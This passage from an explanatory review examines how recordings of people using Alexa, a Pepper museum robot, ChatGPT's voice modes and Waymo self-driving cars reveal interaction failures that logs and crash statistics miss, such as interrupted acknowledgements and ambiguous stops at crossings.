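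The timings also need checking. The silence before the third refusal in the quiz episode lasts 1.6 seconds in the 2018 transcript and 1.2 seconds in the 2019 one, although both come from the same recording. The difference doesn't affect either paper's argument, but it would matter to an auditor measuring the device's delays.

### Older adults at food pantries

The households in the Echo study had a month to get used to the device, and the adults were between their late twenties and mid-fifties. Cuadra, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *On Inclusion*, studied people who had less experience and less time. They set up an Echo Show 10, a model with a screen, beside the food pantry lines at two senior centres in a large US city, and filmed 26 people using it. The participants' average age was 73, and 19 had never used a smart speaker. A researcher explained the wake word, pointed out some suggested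 requests and stayed nearby.

The team divided 56 minutes of video into 221 segments, each starting when someone addressed the device. They judged 68 to be successes, 92 failures and 61 ambiguous. In 70% of the failures, the person had left out the wake word or mispronounced it, for example as "Alexia", "Alexis" or "Alessa". Seven people put the wake word at the end of a request at least once. That is a normal place for a name in English, but it does not work on an Echo.

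The researchers adapted Suchman's columns to compare what the person did with what the device could detect. In one 32-second stretch, a participant leaned towards the screen, looked at it, asked about the weather, tilted from side to side while listening, nodded, read the screen and laughed. The Echo used only the words of the request. Seventeen of the 26 participants leaned towards the device, and 12 did so to repair a failed attempt, usually when the device had not responded. A person would have seen the leaning as an obvious sign that someone wanted attention.

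Politeness caused trouble too. One woman gave her name before asking for the temperature, and the Echo interrupted her after the name to begin a procedure for learning her voice. Three participants completed this procedure, apparently without understanding what it was for. When the Echo did not respond to people who spoke softly, the researchers encouraged them to speak more sternly, and even to imagine that they were upset with it. One woman replied in Spanish that she did not speak so strongly, and she asked to stop after four failed attempts. Because she never woke the device, its log would presumably contain nothing about her.

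Another participant took a deep breath midway through asking about the weather in Paris, and Alexa interrupted with the local forecast. This is typical of systems that treat silence as the end of a speaker's turn.

The overall failure rate may understate how badly some people fared. Those whose first attempts failed often didn't want to continue, so they contributed few segments, while one participant contributed 44. A rate calculated per person would count every participant equally, including the woman who left. The study can't show that age caused these problems, because it had no younger comparison group, most participants were beginners, and they were using the device in a public place in front of a researcher. It does show that many beginners could not reliably get the device to listen even after a demonstration, which a test of its answers would not measure.

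### A woman alone with Alexa

Hall, Albert and Peel (2024), in *Doing Virtual Companionship with Alexa*, studied a woman they call Annabelle, who knew the device well. She had been living with dementia for about 12 years. She lived alone in an apartment, with an Echo in the living room and two light bulbs that she controlled by voice. A camera in the room recorded whenever it detected movement between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. Annabelle could turn it off and delete recordings. After several weeks, the researchers selected and transcribed about 30 minutes of the recordings.

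Much of this was routine. Annabelle would say "Alexa", wait just under a second for the device's light to come on, and ask it to turn the lights on or off. When she asked for a reminder at ten minutes to four, Alexa asked what it was for, and then confirmed that it would remind her at 3:50 p.m. The reply put the time in different words, which let her check that the device had got it right.

When things went wrong, she often commented without using the wake word. When an alarm sounded, she said she didn't appreciate it. After Alexa had played several wrong songs, she stared at it and said, "you're useless", waited three seconds, and added, "utterly useless". She used the wake word to tell Alexa to stop, then called it a stupid woman without using the wake word. Hall and colleagues concluded that she knew what would make the device respond and used this knowledge to complain "off the record".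 Her complaints make the failures visible on the video, but they would not appear in a log of requests.

Annabelle also said things such as "not a clue" and "what am I doing, I don't know" as she moved around the apartment. She wasn't talking to Alexa and didn't wait for an answer. Companies have marketed voice assistants as companions for older people, and Hall and colleagues wanted to know whether she treated hers as one. She came closest when she blamed it for something, but she did not ask it for help when she was confused or distressed. The Echo worked as designed, but an auditor assessing the claim that it is a companion would have good reason to include these moments.

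The paper acknowledges the limits of its method here. Next-turn proof relies on a second party's response, and Annabelle was alone with a device that would not respond without its wake word. The paper infers that she was talking to herself from the missing wake word, the direction of her gaze, and the fact that she didn't pursue an answer. This is reasonable, but weaker than evidence from a conversation between two people. The study also covers only one person, so it can't establish how other people with dementia use such a device.

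### What counting adds

The quiz episode, in which the Kents made five attempts and eventually succeeded, was probably unusual. Mavrina and colleagues gave an Echo Dot to families with children that had never owned a voice assistant, and analysed five weeks of logs from nine of them. For every 100 requests, an average of 10.8 episodes ended with someone giving up on a failed request, and only about 2 ended with a successful repair.

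Families that gave up more often were less satisfied with the device at the end of the study, while the number of successful repairs made no detectable difference to satisfaction. People also simply repeated failed requests less often, with repetitions falling from about 4.5 per 100 requests in the first part of the study to 2.3 in the second. These results come from only nine families, and the drop in repetition only just reached statistical significance. The team found no difference between children and adults in how they repaired requests, but such a small study could easily miss one.

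Because the researchers relied on logs, they could not count how often family members coached each other between requests. They could see help only when the helper spoke to the device. In one case, a boy asked what he could do with his mother and sister and got no reply. A woman took over and eventually got a list of local events by shortening the request to "events" and the name of the city.

Barthel and colleagues followed one household over seven weeks, using recordings that included the talk around its commands. About half of the commands failed at first, and about a quarter failed at the end. Failures seem to have fallen partly because the users changed how they spoke. In one recording, a mother says that they'd like to play a game, then asks, "can we play a game with you", and gets instructions for playing music. About ten minutes later, she succeeds by asking what games there are.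 Over time, the household stopped using statements like her first attempt as commands and dropped most questions beginning with "can we" or "can you".

The failure rate may have fallen because users learned what worked, or because they stopped asking for things the device couldn't do. Barthel and colleagues consider both explanations plausible, but an auditor who saw only the falling rate could conclude that the device had improved. The rate also depends on the scoring, which counted a command as successful if the response fitted it. A "stop" that ended the wrong song was therefore a success, so the more often people stopped unwanted music, the lower the failure rate would be.

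The same household shows why accurate speech recognition is not enough. The Echo's transcript was wrong for about 10% of the commands in its log, but a third (149 of 447) of the commands that the researchers could classify failed. The two figures cover different sets of commands, since the second includes those missing from the log. Even so, transcription accuracy alone would have made the device seem much better than its users found it.

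### Assistants built on language models

Recordings of the older Alexa give an auditor specific problems to look for in Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, but they can't establish which of those problems remain. The Kents' difficulty with "set" and "enable" is the most likely to have eased, because language models are good at recognising different ways of asking for the same thing. The failures at the food pantries mostly happened before the device had a request to interpret, so a better language model would not fix them unless the designers also changed how people wake the device.

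Mishearing could become harder to notice with language models. Isabel knew at once that jazz was wrong, and "b b intro" was obviously not what Emma had said, but a language model that receives the wrong words may still produce a fluent and sensible answer. To find such cases, an auditor would need to compare an independent recording of the request with the text that reached the model, as Reeves and Porcheron did for the New Year's party.

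New recordings should also run continuously at least some of the time, so that they include people who never manage to wake the device. If designers remove the wake word to help those people, the assistant must work out who is talking to it. Annabelle knew that Alexa would not respond unless she said its name, so she could call it useless without getting a reply.

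## A museum robot and ChatGPT's voice mode

Unlike the Echo, neither Pepper, a humanoid robot, nor ChatGPT's advanced voice mode needed a wake word before each request. Once a conversation began, both treated any speech they detected as something to answer. Pepper's replies followed rules that programmers had written, while a large language model generated ChatGPT's. Comparing recordings of the two can help show which problems language models removed and which remained.

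### Bystanders who explained the robot

In July 2022, a Pepper robot stood in the hall of the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, a large science museum in Paris, and talked with visitors on a wide range of topics. Researchers recorded 100 of these encounters, and another 100 in a laboratory inside the museum. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, searched the recordings for moments when the robot caused obvious trouble but people still treated what it did as relevant. They found that bystanders regularly described what the robot was doing, loudly enough for the person talking to it to hear.

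In one recording, a visitor asks Pepper for a joke while it is dancing. Pepper keeps dancing and says nothing. Two people standing behind the visitor explain that it hasn't finished its dance and that the visitor is disturbing it. Pepper then says that anyone who wants it to stop only has to say "stop dancing". The visitor says this, and 1.7 seconds later Pepper replies that it can't, because it isn't dancing. Everyone laughs, and one bystander says the robot is "trolling", which turns Pepper's rejection of its own instruction into a practical joke.

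In another recording, a visitor called Sam asks what "Pepper" means. The robot explains the English word and says it has this name because it is there to add some spice to your life. Sam moves back, which leaves a child, Emilie, facing the robot. She laughs and jumps towards it, and Pepper says "Excuse me?", a phrase it was programmed to produce whenever it detected sound but could not identify words. Emilie looks round at Sam and another bystander, then shouts that she didn't say anything. The other bystander tells her that she hasn't introduced herself. Sam adds that the robot has introduced itself, so now she should, and Emilie tells it, "My name is Emilie."

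Pepper had answered Sam's question and then failed to interpret a laugh. The bystanders treated these two events as an introduction that Emilie had not finished, although Pepper had not asked for her name. Once she gave it, it looked as if the robot had been waiting for it.

Rudaz and Licoppe argue that calling a robot "social" because it can speak and move its arms hides the work that people do to make its behaviour fit. The bystanders' work would have been part of what impressed a visitor. The robot's records could mislead an auditor in the same way, since they might show a self-introduction, a request to repeat and a child's name in a sensible order. To find the failure, the auditor would need a recording of the bystanders and information about what made the robot say "Excuse me?" Suchman put this second kind of information in her fourth column.

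The bystanders may not have believed their own explanations. The remark about trolling could have been a joke, and Sam had good reason to teach a child manners regardless of why the robot had asked its question. Rudaz and Licoppe do not claim that anyone was deliberately covering for the robot. They selected these cases because people had kept the encounter going, and they did not count how often this happened. The study therefore can't show how much other people shaped a typical visitor's impression.

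### How silence-based turn-taking works

Rudaz and colleagues compared one of the museum encounters with 11 video recordings of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. Rudaz made the recordings in Brittany in 2025 for a study of how older adults use voice systems. People talked to ChatGPT on their phones while doing something else, such as playing cards or reading the newspaper. Everyone spoke French.

ChatGPT was far better than Pepper at working out what to say. To decide when to say it, both relied on silence-based turn-taking, which works roughly like this:

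1. A voice activity detector sorts incoming sound into speech and everything else.
2. When the speech stops, the system starts timing the silence.
3. If the silence reaches a set length, such as half a second, the system treats the user's turn as complete.
4. The system produces a reply to whatever it heard.

In advanced voice mode, speech that the detector picked up while ChatGPT was talking also made it stop.

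None of these steps checks whether the user had finished a sentence, who the sentence was for, or whether it needed an answer. An "uh huh" and a remark to a friend both reach the detector as a burst of speech followed by silence, just as a question does, so the system replies to them too.

Designers can make the silence threshold longer so that the system cuts users off less often, but it may then feel sluggish, as OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. A longer threshold would help someone who pauses to think. It would do little for someone who says "uh huh" and then waits quietly for the machine to continue, because the silence would still reach the threshold.

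Rudaz and colleagues use the phrase "omnirelevance of speech" to describe how the machines responded to any speech they detected but not to anything else, such as gestures or where people were looking. The phrase also covers how people came to plan their own talk around the chance that the machine would answer it.

### Three goodbyes to Pepper

In the museum excerpt, two visitors, Tom and Ana, end a trial conversation with Pepper. Tom stands in front of the robot, and Ana watches from a table. A screen on Pepper's chest displays the words the robot has recognised, or a question mark if it has recognised none.

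Tom has just asked Pepper whether it needs to work. He turns towards Ana and says something quietly, apparently about whether she has a question. Pepper does not react. Tom then turns back, leans in and says more loudly, "Goodbye, have a good day." Pepper asks, "Do you have to leave?", which is a reasonable response to an abrupt goodbye. Tom apologises and says he has to go. Ana murmurs, "You are not very smart." She is addressing the robot, but so quietly that only Tom is likely to hear.

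Pepper says "Understood", puts its hands on its hips, raises its left fist and stops moving. Tom looks at it for a moment, then hesitantly raises his right hand, opens it, closes it into a fist, and says "bye" with a small thrust towards the robot. Pepper lowers its arm and wishes him a good day. Tom made the raised fist a farewell gesture by copying it and saying "bye", since nothing earlier in the recording shows that it was one.

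The conversation could have ended well here, but Tom politely wishes Pepper a good day in return. Pepper detects speech and asks again, "Do you have to leave?" Tom answers loudly that he has to go, then switches to the verb Pepper used, apparently to make himself easier to understand. Pepper agrees and begins the same arm movements again. Tom says "salut", which is French for either "bye" or "hello", and Pepper replies "Hello." Ana laughs and gets up to leave. As she tells Tom that she has exactly the same thing at home, Pepper says "What?", but neither of them answers or looks at it.

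Each goodbye gave Pepper more speech to respond to, so Tom and Ana could only end the encounter by ignoring the robot. Until then, Tom had leaned towards Pepper and spoken louder, more slowly and more clearly when talking to it. He and Ana had talked to each other so quietly that the researchers' recorders barely picked them up.

Rudaz and colleagues call these quiet exchanges aside sequences. Conversation analysts already used the term "side sequence" for a short exchange that interrupts the main activity, such as one card player explaining a rule to another. Everyone at the table can hear a side sequence, even if it isn't meant for them. People design an aside sequence so that the machine can't detect it, for example by speaking softly or gesturing.

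Aside sequences, a kind of accommodation work, are a problem for an auditor who relies on the robot's records. Ana gave her opinion of the robot in an aside, the only form that kept it out of those records.

### A card game with three cards

In the second excerpt, Cédric is learning a card game from ChatGPT. He holds the phone with the camera on. Guillaume and Adrien, who are also playing, know the game better than he does.

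ChatGPT says that each player receives a certain number of cards, and Guillaume begins to deal. Cédric asks how many, but ChatGPT continues with the rules about straights and groups. Guillaume stops dealing, holds up three fingers in front of Cédric and mouths "three". Cédric now has an answer from someone who knows the game, but he still tells ChatGPT to wait and asks again. After 2.5 seconds, it says that players generally start with ten cards and can adjust this as they wish.

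Adrien quietly asks Guillaume, "Ten cards?" Guillaume shakes his head, holds up three fingers and mouths "three" again. Cédric then tells ChatGPT that "he" would prefer to play with three. ChatGPT, which had just described ten as a good number to start with, replies that three cards each is perfect to start with. Adrien smiles and gives a very soft laugh.

A log of the conversation would show only that Cédric, a beginner, asked ChatGPT how many cards to deal, received an answer and mentioned another player's preference. The video shows that both experienced players doubted the answer as soon as they heard it, and that one of them found the change of mind funny. They used fingers, lips, head shakes and whispers to express their doubts, which Cédric tactfully presented to ChatGPT as a preference.

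The players made no effort to hide their gestures from the phone's camera. Rudaz and colleagues take this as evidence that the players weren't trying to keep secrets from ChatGPT. They avoided only audible speech, which would set off a reply.

The players may also have kept their voices down so that Cédric could hear the phone. People mouth answers to a friend on an ordinary telephone call too, where voice activity detection isn't a concern. Nobody in this excerpt triggers an unwanted reply by speaking at the wrong moment, so the recording doesn't show whether the players were trying to avoid one. The third excerpt gives stronger evidence that the machine itself was shaping how people talked.

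### Emma stops saying yes

Emma has lost her central vision to macular degeneration and cannot read a newspaper without special equipment. She has never used a voice system before. She points the phone's camera at a newspaper and wants ChatGPT to read an article aloud in French.

As it talks, she does what a considerate listener normally does and briefly acknowledges what it says. Five times, ChatGPT starts its next sentence, breaks off and starts again:

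| Emma's acknowledgement | Where ChatGPT breaks off | Silence | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | "I see that the text-" | 1.0 seconds | Says "Exactly!" and goes on describing the article |
| "Alright" | "and mentions the firs-" | 1.1 seconds | Says "Yes!" and goes on describing the article |
| "OK" | "Dear citiz-" | 2.7 seconds | Goes on reading |
| "Absolutely" | "Do you want me to-" | 1.5 seconds | Says "Perfect" and gives a summary |
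| "There you go" | "Dear-" | 1.0 seconds | Says "I continue" and goes on reading |

Emma gave her acknowledgements just after ChatGPT finished a sentence, when a person reading aloud would expect an "OK". But ChatGPT had not finished its turn, so it treated each one as an interruption. It also reacted with a short delay and had already begun another sentence by the time it stopped, which made it hard for Emma to tell that she had caused the stop.

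Another acknowledgement supports this explanation. After ChatGPT's second restart, Emma says "yes" again, but whispers it, and ChatGPT continues without a break. This "yes" comes at a similar point to her first, and the obvious difference is the volume.

Although the turn-taking system had forced ChatGPT to stop, the language model helped by producing a reply that fitted what Emma had meant. After three of the interruptions, ChatGPT responded to her acknowledgement with a comment, such as "Exactly!" After her "OK", it went on with the article. Rudaz and colleagues regard this as a form of conversational competence.

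Emma also wanted to hear the whole article, and ChatGPT agreed to read it to her. After she said "Absolutely", it summarised the article instead, and she had to tell it, "I don't want the summary, I want the reading." This mistake had little to do with timing, and testers could catch it by asking ChatGPT to read a page aloud. To catch the interruptions, they would need to include someone who listens the way Emma does.

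After the fifth interruption, Emma twists her mouth and clicks her tongue. People often do this when they notice they have made a slip, and Rudaz and colleagues suggest that she was reacting to her own "There you go". She gives no more acknowledgements in the several minutes that remain, and ChatGPT does not break off again.

The click could equally have expressed annoyance with ChatGPT, and Emma may have had less reason to speak once it was reading the article without stopping. However, the connection between her earlier acknowledgements and the interruptions holds regardless of how one interprets the click. If she did learn to keep quiet, an auditor who sampled only the end of the session would find a smooth reading and a silent user, and would not know that she had stopped acknowledging ChatGPT to avoid interrupting it.

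Pelikan and Broth found a related kind of learning in an earlier study of Nao, another humanoid robot. Nao could hear only during short periods, and people gradually worked out when to speak to it. Emma instead had to learn when to stay silent, because ChatGPT could hear nearly everything.

### How much the recordings can establish

Eleven recordings are too few to show how often voice systems interrupt people or how many users change the way they talk. Rudaz made all of them in one region of France, and the two published excerpts feature people he already knew. Rudaz and colleagues say their approach gives limited grounds for generalising beyond the excerpts they analysed.

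Rudaz also took part in the card game as the player called Adrien, who quietly asks "Ten cards?" and laughs when ChatGPT changes its answer. He knew what he was studying, so his whispering is weak evidence of how people ordinarily behave. Guillaume's silent answers are better evidence, although Rudaz had told the other players beforehand that he was studying how older people use voice systems. All three authors examined each excerpt together in two data sessions, and analysts from outside the project examined it in at least one more, to avoid relying on one person's reading.

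Rudaz and colleagues suggest that people made more effort to stay undetected near the phone running ChatGPT, because it detected speech so well. With Pepper, they could often just avoid leaning in, whereas near the phone Guillaume went as far as mouthing his words. But Tom and Ana also spoke very softly near Pepper, and the settings differed. Tom and Ana were in a museum trial whose only purpose was to talk to a robot, while the card players were in a fairly quiet home and had a game to get on with. The excerpts show that people had to accommodate both machines, but they can't show whether one required more work than the other.

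When Rudaz and colleagues wrote the paper, OpenAI had not disclosed how advanced voice mode decided that a turn was over. They inferred that it relied on silence, because the documentation for the developer version included a setting for the length of silence and users complained that ChatGPT interrupted them when they paused. OpenAI has since confirmed this in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), its announcement of a replacement, which says that the older mode relied on silence and could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn.

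### Voice systems that listen while they speak

GPT-Live became the default for ChatGPT's voice conversations in July 2026. It is a full-duplex system, so it can listen and speak at the same time. It has no separate component that waits for silence. According to OpenAI, the voice model itself decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. OpenAI also says the model waits when users stop to think and is less easily distracted by nearby conversations.

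At launch, GPT-Live did not work with video, and OpenAI directed people who needed the camera to the older voice modes. Emma and Cédric both used the camera, so they would still have had the old turn-taking.

The strongest evidence of improvement concerns acknowledgements like Emma's. In *InteractionBench*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) played short recorded phrases, mostly "ok" and "mhm", to voice systems while they were answering. The phrases derailed one of 30 answers from GPT-Live, 17% of those from Google's Gemini Live, and half of those from GPT-Realtime-2.1, an OpenAI model for developers. The researchers ran the last two with a silence threshold of half a second. The phrases came at roughly fixed times, about four and nine seconds into an answer, whereas Emma spoke just as sentences ended. Still, the result suggests that her problem had become rare in OpenAI's newest system and remained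 common in another that developers could still use in their products.

It is less certain that GPT-Live waits through pauses. When He and colleagues inserted 1.5 seconds of silence into the middle of a sentence, GPT-Live appeared to wait in 23 of 30 cases. But connection delays meant that its speech reached the listener about 1.5 seconds late. It had started speaking during 28 of the 30 pauses, according to the clock on OpenAI's server. A user with a faster connection might therefore be interrupted more often.

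It is also unclear how well current products handle a user's remark to a friend. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) reports results for two commercial systems on a test in which the user briefly talks to someone else. GPT-4o Realtime, an older OpenAI model, responded in 91% of cases, and Gemini Live responded in none. But Gemini Live responded in 70% of cases when the test used background speech instead, so a system can handle one kind of overheard talk well and another badly.

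OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live for developers included speech addressed to someone other than the model. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports an overall gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a set of full-duplex tests. Readers can't tell from this overall figure how often the model answered a remark meant for someone else.

Group conversations are harder still. *MP-Bench* (2026) found that nearly all the voice systems it tested did no better than guessing at when to speak in turn-based games, where players often have to infer whose turn it is. A text model given a transcript with the speakers labelled was almost always right. The voice systems mainly struggled to recognise when a turn had passed to them without anyone saying so, and to stay silent when nobody was addressing them. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight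 full-duplex systems, which can listen while speaking, all with publicly available models. Some still talked during turns that called for silence, so the ability to listen continuously is evidently not enough for a system to tell whom people are talking to.

These tests used scripted conversations and mostly synthetic speech. They can show whether a system responds to "mhm" but not whether people at a real card table have stopped whispering. Someone who learned to keep quiet around an earlier voice mode might keep doing so even when it is no longer necessary. New recordings of people using GPT-Live at home could settle this, especially if they included both experienced users and beginners like Emma.

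Auditors would need the original audio for this work. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live handles speech as a continuous stream, but ChatGPT's message display and parts of its safety and analytics systems still need separate turns. A server therefore divides the overlapping talk into messages afterwards. It doesn't necessarily give a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant its own message, and it is meant to keep the assistant's displayed answers coherent even when the user speaks during them. This makes the text easier to read, but it could remove the evidence that an answer broke off when the user said "OK".

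## Self-driving cars and cleaning robots in public places

Drivers and pedestrians take turns too, mostly without speaking. At an American junction with a stop sign on every road, whoever arrives first is supposed to go first, but cars often arrive at almost the same moment. One driver then edges forward or hangs back, and the other takes this as a claim to go first or an offer to wait. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Barry Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction at Stockholm University, lists five elements of movement that people combine in this way: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. An analyst can apply next-turn proof to traffic because a driver's next move shows how they interpreted another car slowing down.

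### The halting problem

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat while trying out self-driving cars. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the team relied on these videos because companies keep their cars' road performance secret. People chose what to upload, so the collection can't show how often a problem occurs.

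The main problem the team found was that when a car stopped, the people around it could not tell whether it was yielding to them or had stopped for some other reason. The researchers called this the halting problem (unrelated to the one in the theory of computing). Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, explain how it can lead to a stand-off. The self-driving car seems to be waiting for another car, but starts to move just as the other car does. Both may then stop, and each driver again has to work out who will go.

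Some stops had trivial causes. Brown mentions a driver who was slow to enter a four-way junction and a traffic cone slightly out of place. Two human drivers would usually clear up such a misunderstanding with a gesture, a glance or the horn. In the videos, self-driving cars most often responded to unusual situations by stopping.

Designers generally regard stopping as the safe choice when the software can't continue. Engineers call the stable state a car falls back to a "minimal risk condition", which in practice usually means standing still. Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding on them, objects in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that human interaction has no "time-out mode". People near a stopped car still have to decide what the stop means, just as someone who asks a question and gets no answer has to interpret the silence.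 Some engineers also doubt the default. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) proposes rethinking minimal risk conditions through driving systems that interact with people.

### Eleven seconds at the kerb

In one video, a family of four is waiting at the kerb to cross a residential street in the United States. There is no pedestrian crossing. The table follows the University of Copenhagen's description of what happened, with an interpretation of each move beside it.

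| What happened | What the move shows |
|---|---|
| The car slows down as it approaches | |
| The two adults wave it on | They took the slowing as an offer to let them cross, and declined |
| The car stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds | Its movement does not fit the wave |
| The family starts to cross | They now take the stop as yielding |
| The car starts to move | It does not hold the stop for them |
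| The family jumps back onto the pavement | They take the movement as a danger |
| The person in the back seat opens the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!" | The passenger treats the car's behaviour as needing an apology |

The pedestrian's wave is the most useful evidence here, because people have little reason to wave a car on unless they think it may be stopping for them. A human driver would normally have driven on, or waved back to insist that the pedestrian go first. The car did neither, and the longer it stood there, the more it must have looked as though it was insisting. After 11 seconds, it was reasonable for the pedestrian to step into the road.

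Brown attributes the episode to the car's inability to understand people's signals. The video supports only the narrower claim that the car's movements did not fit what the family was doing. It can't show whether the software missed the wave, detected it but could not use it, or followed a rule about people standing close to the road. It also can't show why the car moved off when it did. Engineers would fix each of these problems differently, and would need the company's records to know which one they had. Without those records, an analyst using Suchman's four-column layout would have to leave the design rationale column empty.

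A test that checked only whether the car hit a pedestrian would count this episode as a success.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Crash statistics are much more favourable to driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, carried out the most recent large independent comparison. It examined crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving robotaxis from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project.

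IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains how researchers made the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers comparable. During the years studied, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in which any company's automation was in control. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

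Waymo publishes its own comparison, based on crash reports that outsiders can check. Another comparison, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), used insurance claims, which don't depend on anyone calling the police.

| Comparison | Miles covered | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes |
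| Waymo | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims |

The insurance study also found reductions of 86% and 90% compared with newer human-driven cars that had modern driver assistance. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

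All three comparisons cover only Waymo. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS therefore considers it impossible to know the other companies' crash rates. It also warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Smart Cities Dive reports that, in the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. If unexpected stops were making Waymo's cars dangerous, one would expect these crashes to be more frequent. The reduction was larger, at 91%, for crashes in which the Waymo rear-ended another vehicle.

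The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites a study in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022. This share can be high simply because other kinds of crash are rare. In Waymo's figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers.

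Waymo's cars also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. There is no sign in these figures that misunderstandings over yielding make Waymo's cars more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers are. Brown did call these misunderstandings potentially "downright dangerous", and the family at the kerb had to jump out of the way.

### How a car can crash less and still disrupt traffic

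When a self-driving car's software cannot reliably predict whether a pedestrian will step out, stopping makes a collision less likely, but the people around the car may have to wait, steer round it or work out what it is doing. Crash statistics reflect the lower risk but not this disruption, because they count only collisions and most halts don't involve one.

Other people's accommodation work, such as stepping back, making room or hurrying past, may also keep some crashes out of the statistics. The family at the kerb prevented a possible collision by jumping back, but in a crash database this looks the same as a collision that the car avoided by itself. People also jump out of the way of human drivers, so this would bias the comparison only if they had to do it more often around driverless cars. None of the crash studies measured whether they do.

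Crash reports do contain some evidence about stopping. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal reports from all operators to compare the kinds of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, automated cars were stationary at impact in about 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%.

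These figures could mean that automated cars stop where a human driver would keep moving, or that they brake early enough to have already stopped when another driver hits them. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need to see what happened in the seconds before each crash and whether the other driver could have understood the stop.

The written part of a crash report is a poor substitute for a recording, because the operator writes it. Jang used a language model to classify the reports and checked the results against separate data on where the vehicles had made contact. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, according to the contact data. The model, working from the operators' descriptions, classified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of those.

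According to Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, welcomed the IIHS study as a reason to judge these cars on data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video". That is sound advice for estimating crash risk, but even data from a billion miles would not reveal ambiguous stops if nobody recorded them.

### Later software and recent stoppages

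Public evidence doesn't clearly show whether newer software has changed how self-driving cars yield. The most direct evidence is an account Brown gave Stockholm University in February 2026, after filming cars then in service in the United States. Brown said the cars still drove up to four-way intersections, stopped, and took a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they moved off at the same time as another car and stopped again. This suggests that the problem persisted through several years of development, but the account doesn't give the number of recordings or compare software versions.

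Companies have changed their software after particular failures. Waymo's cars stopped in the road during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when the traffic lights went out, and the company later updated them to handle dark signals better. But an update may not fully fix a problem. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, relaying a report in The Verge, counts at least 24 school-bus violations by Waymo's cars in Austin since the start of the 2025 school year. In these cases the cars kept going when they should have stopped, and at least four came after a software recall meant to fix the problem. An auditor would therefore want recordings from after an update as well as the announcement of it.

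Researchers are also preparing training material about yielding. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on training driving models, includes a scene in which a large truck blocks an intersection. One answer about the scene explains that the truck pausing halfway through its manoeuvre "does not necessarily mean it is yielding". A model could learn from this to be careful when other vehicles pause, but it would not necessarily learn to make its own pauses easier to understand.

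Meanwhile, Waymo's cars have continued to block roads:

- In December 2025, a video of three Waymos in a San Francisco street went viral. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, describes how one car had lightly collided with another that was apparently pulling out of a driveway. Both stopped and blocked a third.
- On 4 July 2026, Waymos idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, as Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports.
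- On 17 November 2026, a video spread of a Waymo that had become stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, it reversed through the lowered barrier to get clear.
- The next day, a Waymo blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* records that the company paused its service across the area at around 11 a.m.

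A woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos that would not move when the light turned green, and finally called the police, according to Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*.

Most of these incidents differ from the halting problem because nobody would mistake a car with a flat battery for one giving way. They are also much easier to count, and California has begun counting them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to learn of such stoppages only from social media and news reports. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, companies must report every "vehicle immobilization", a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it, in person or remotely. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for the first quarterly reports.

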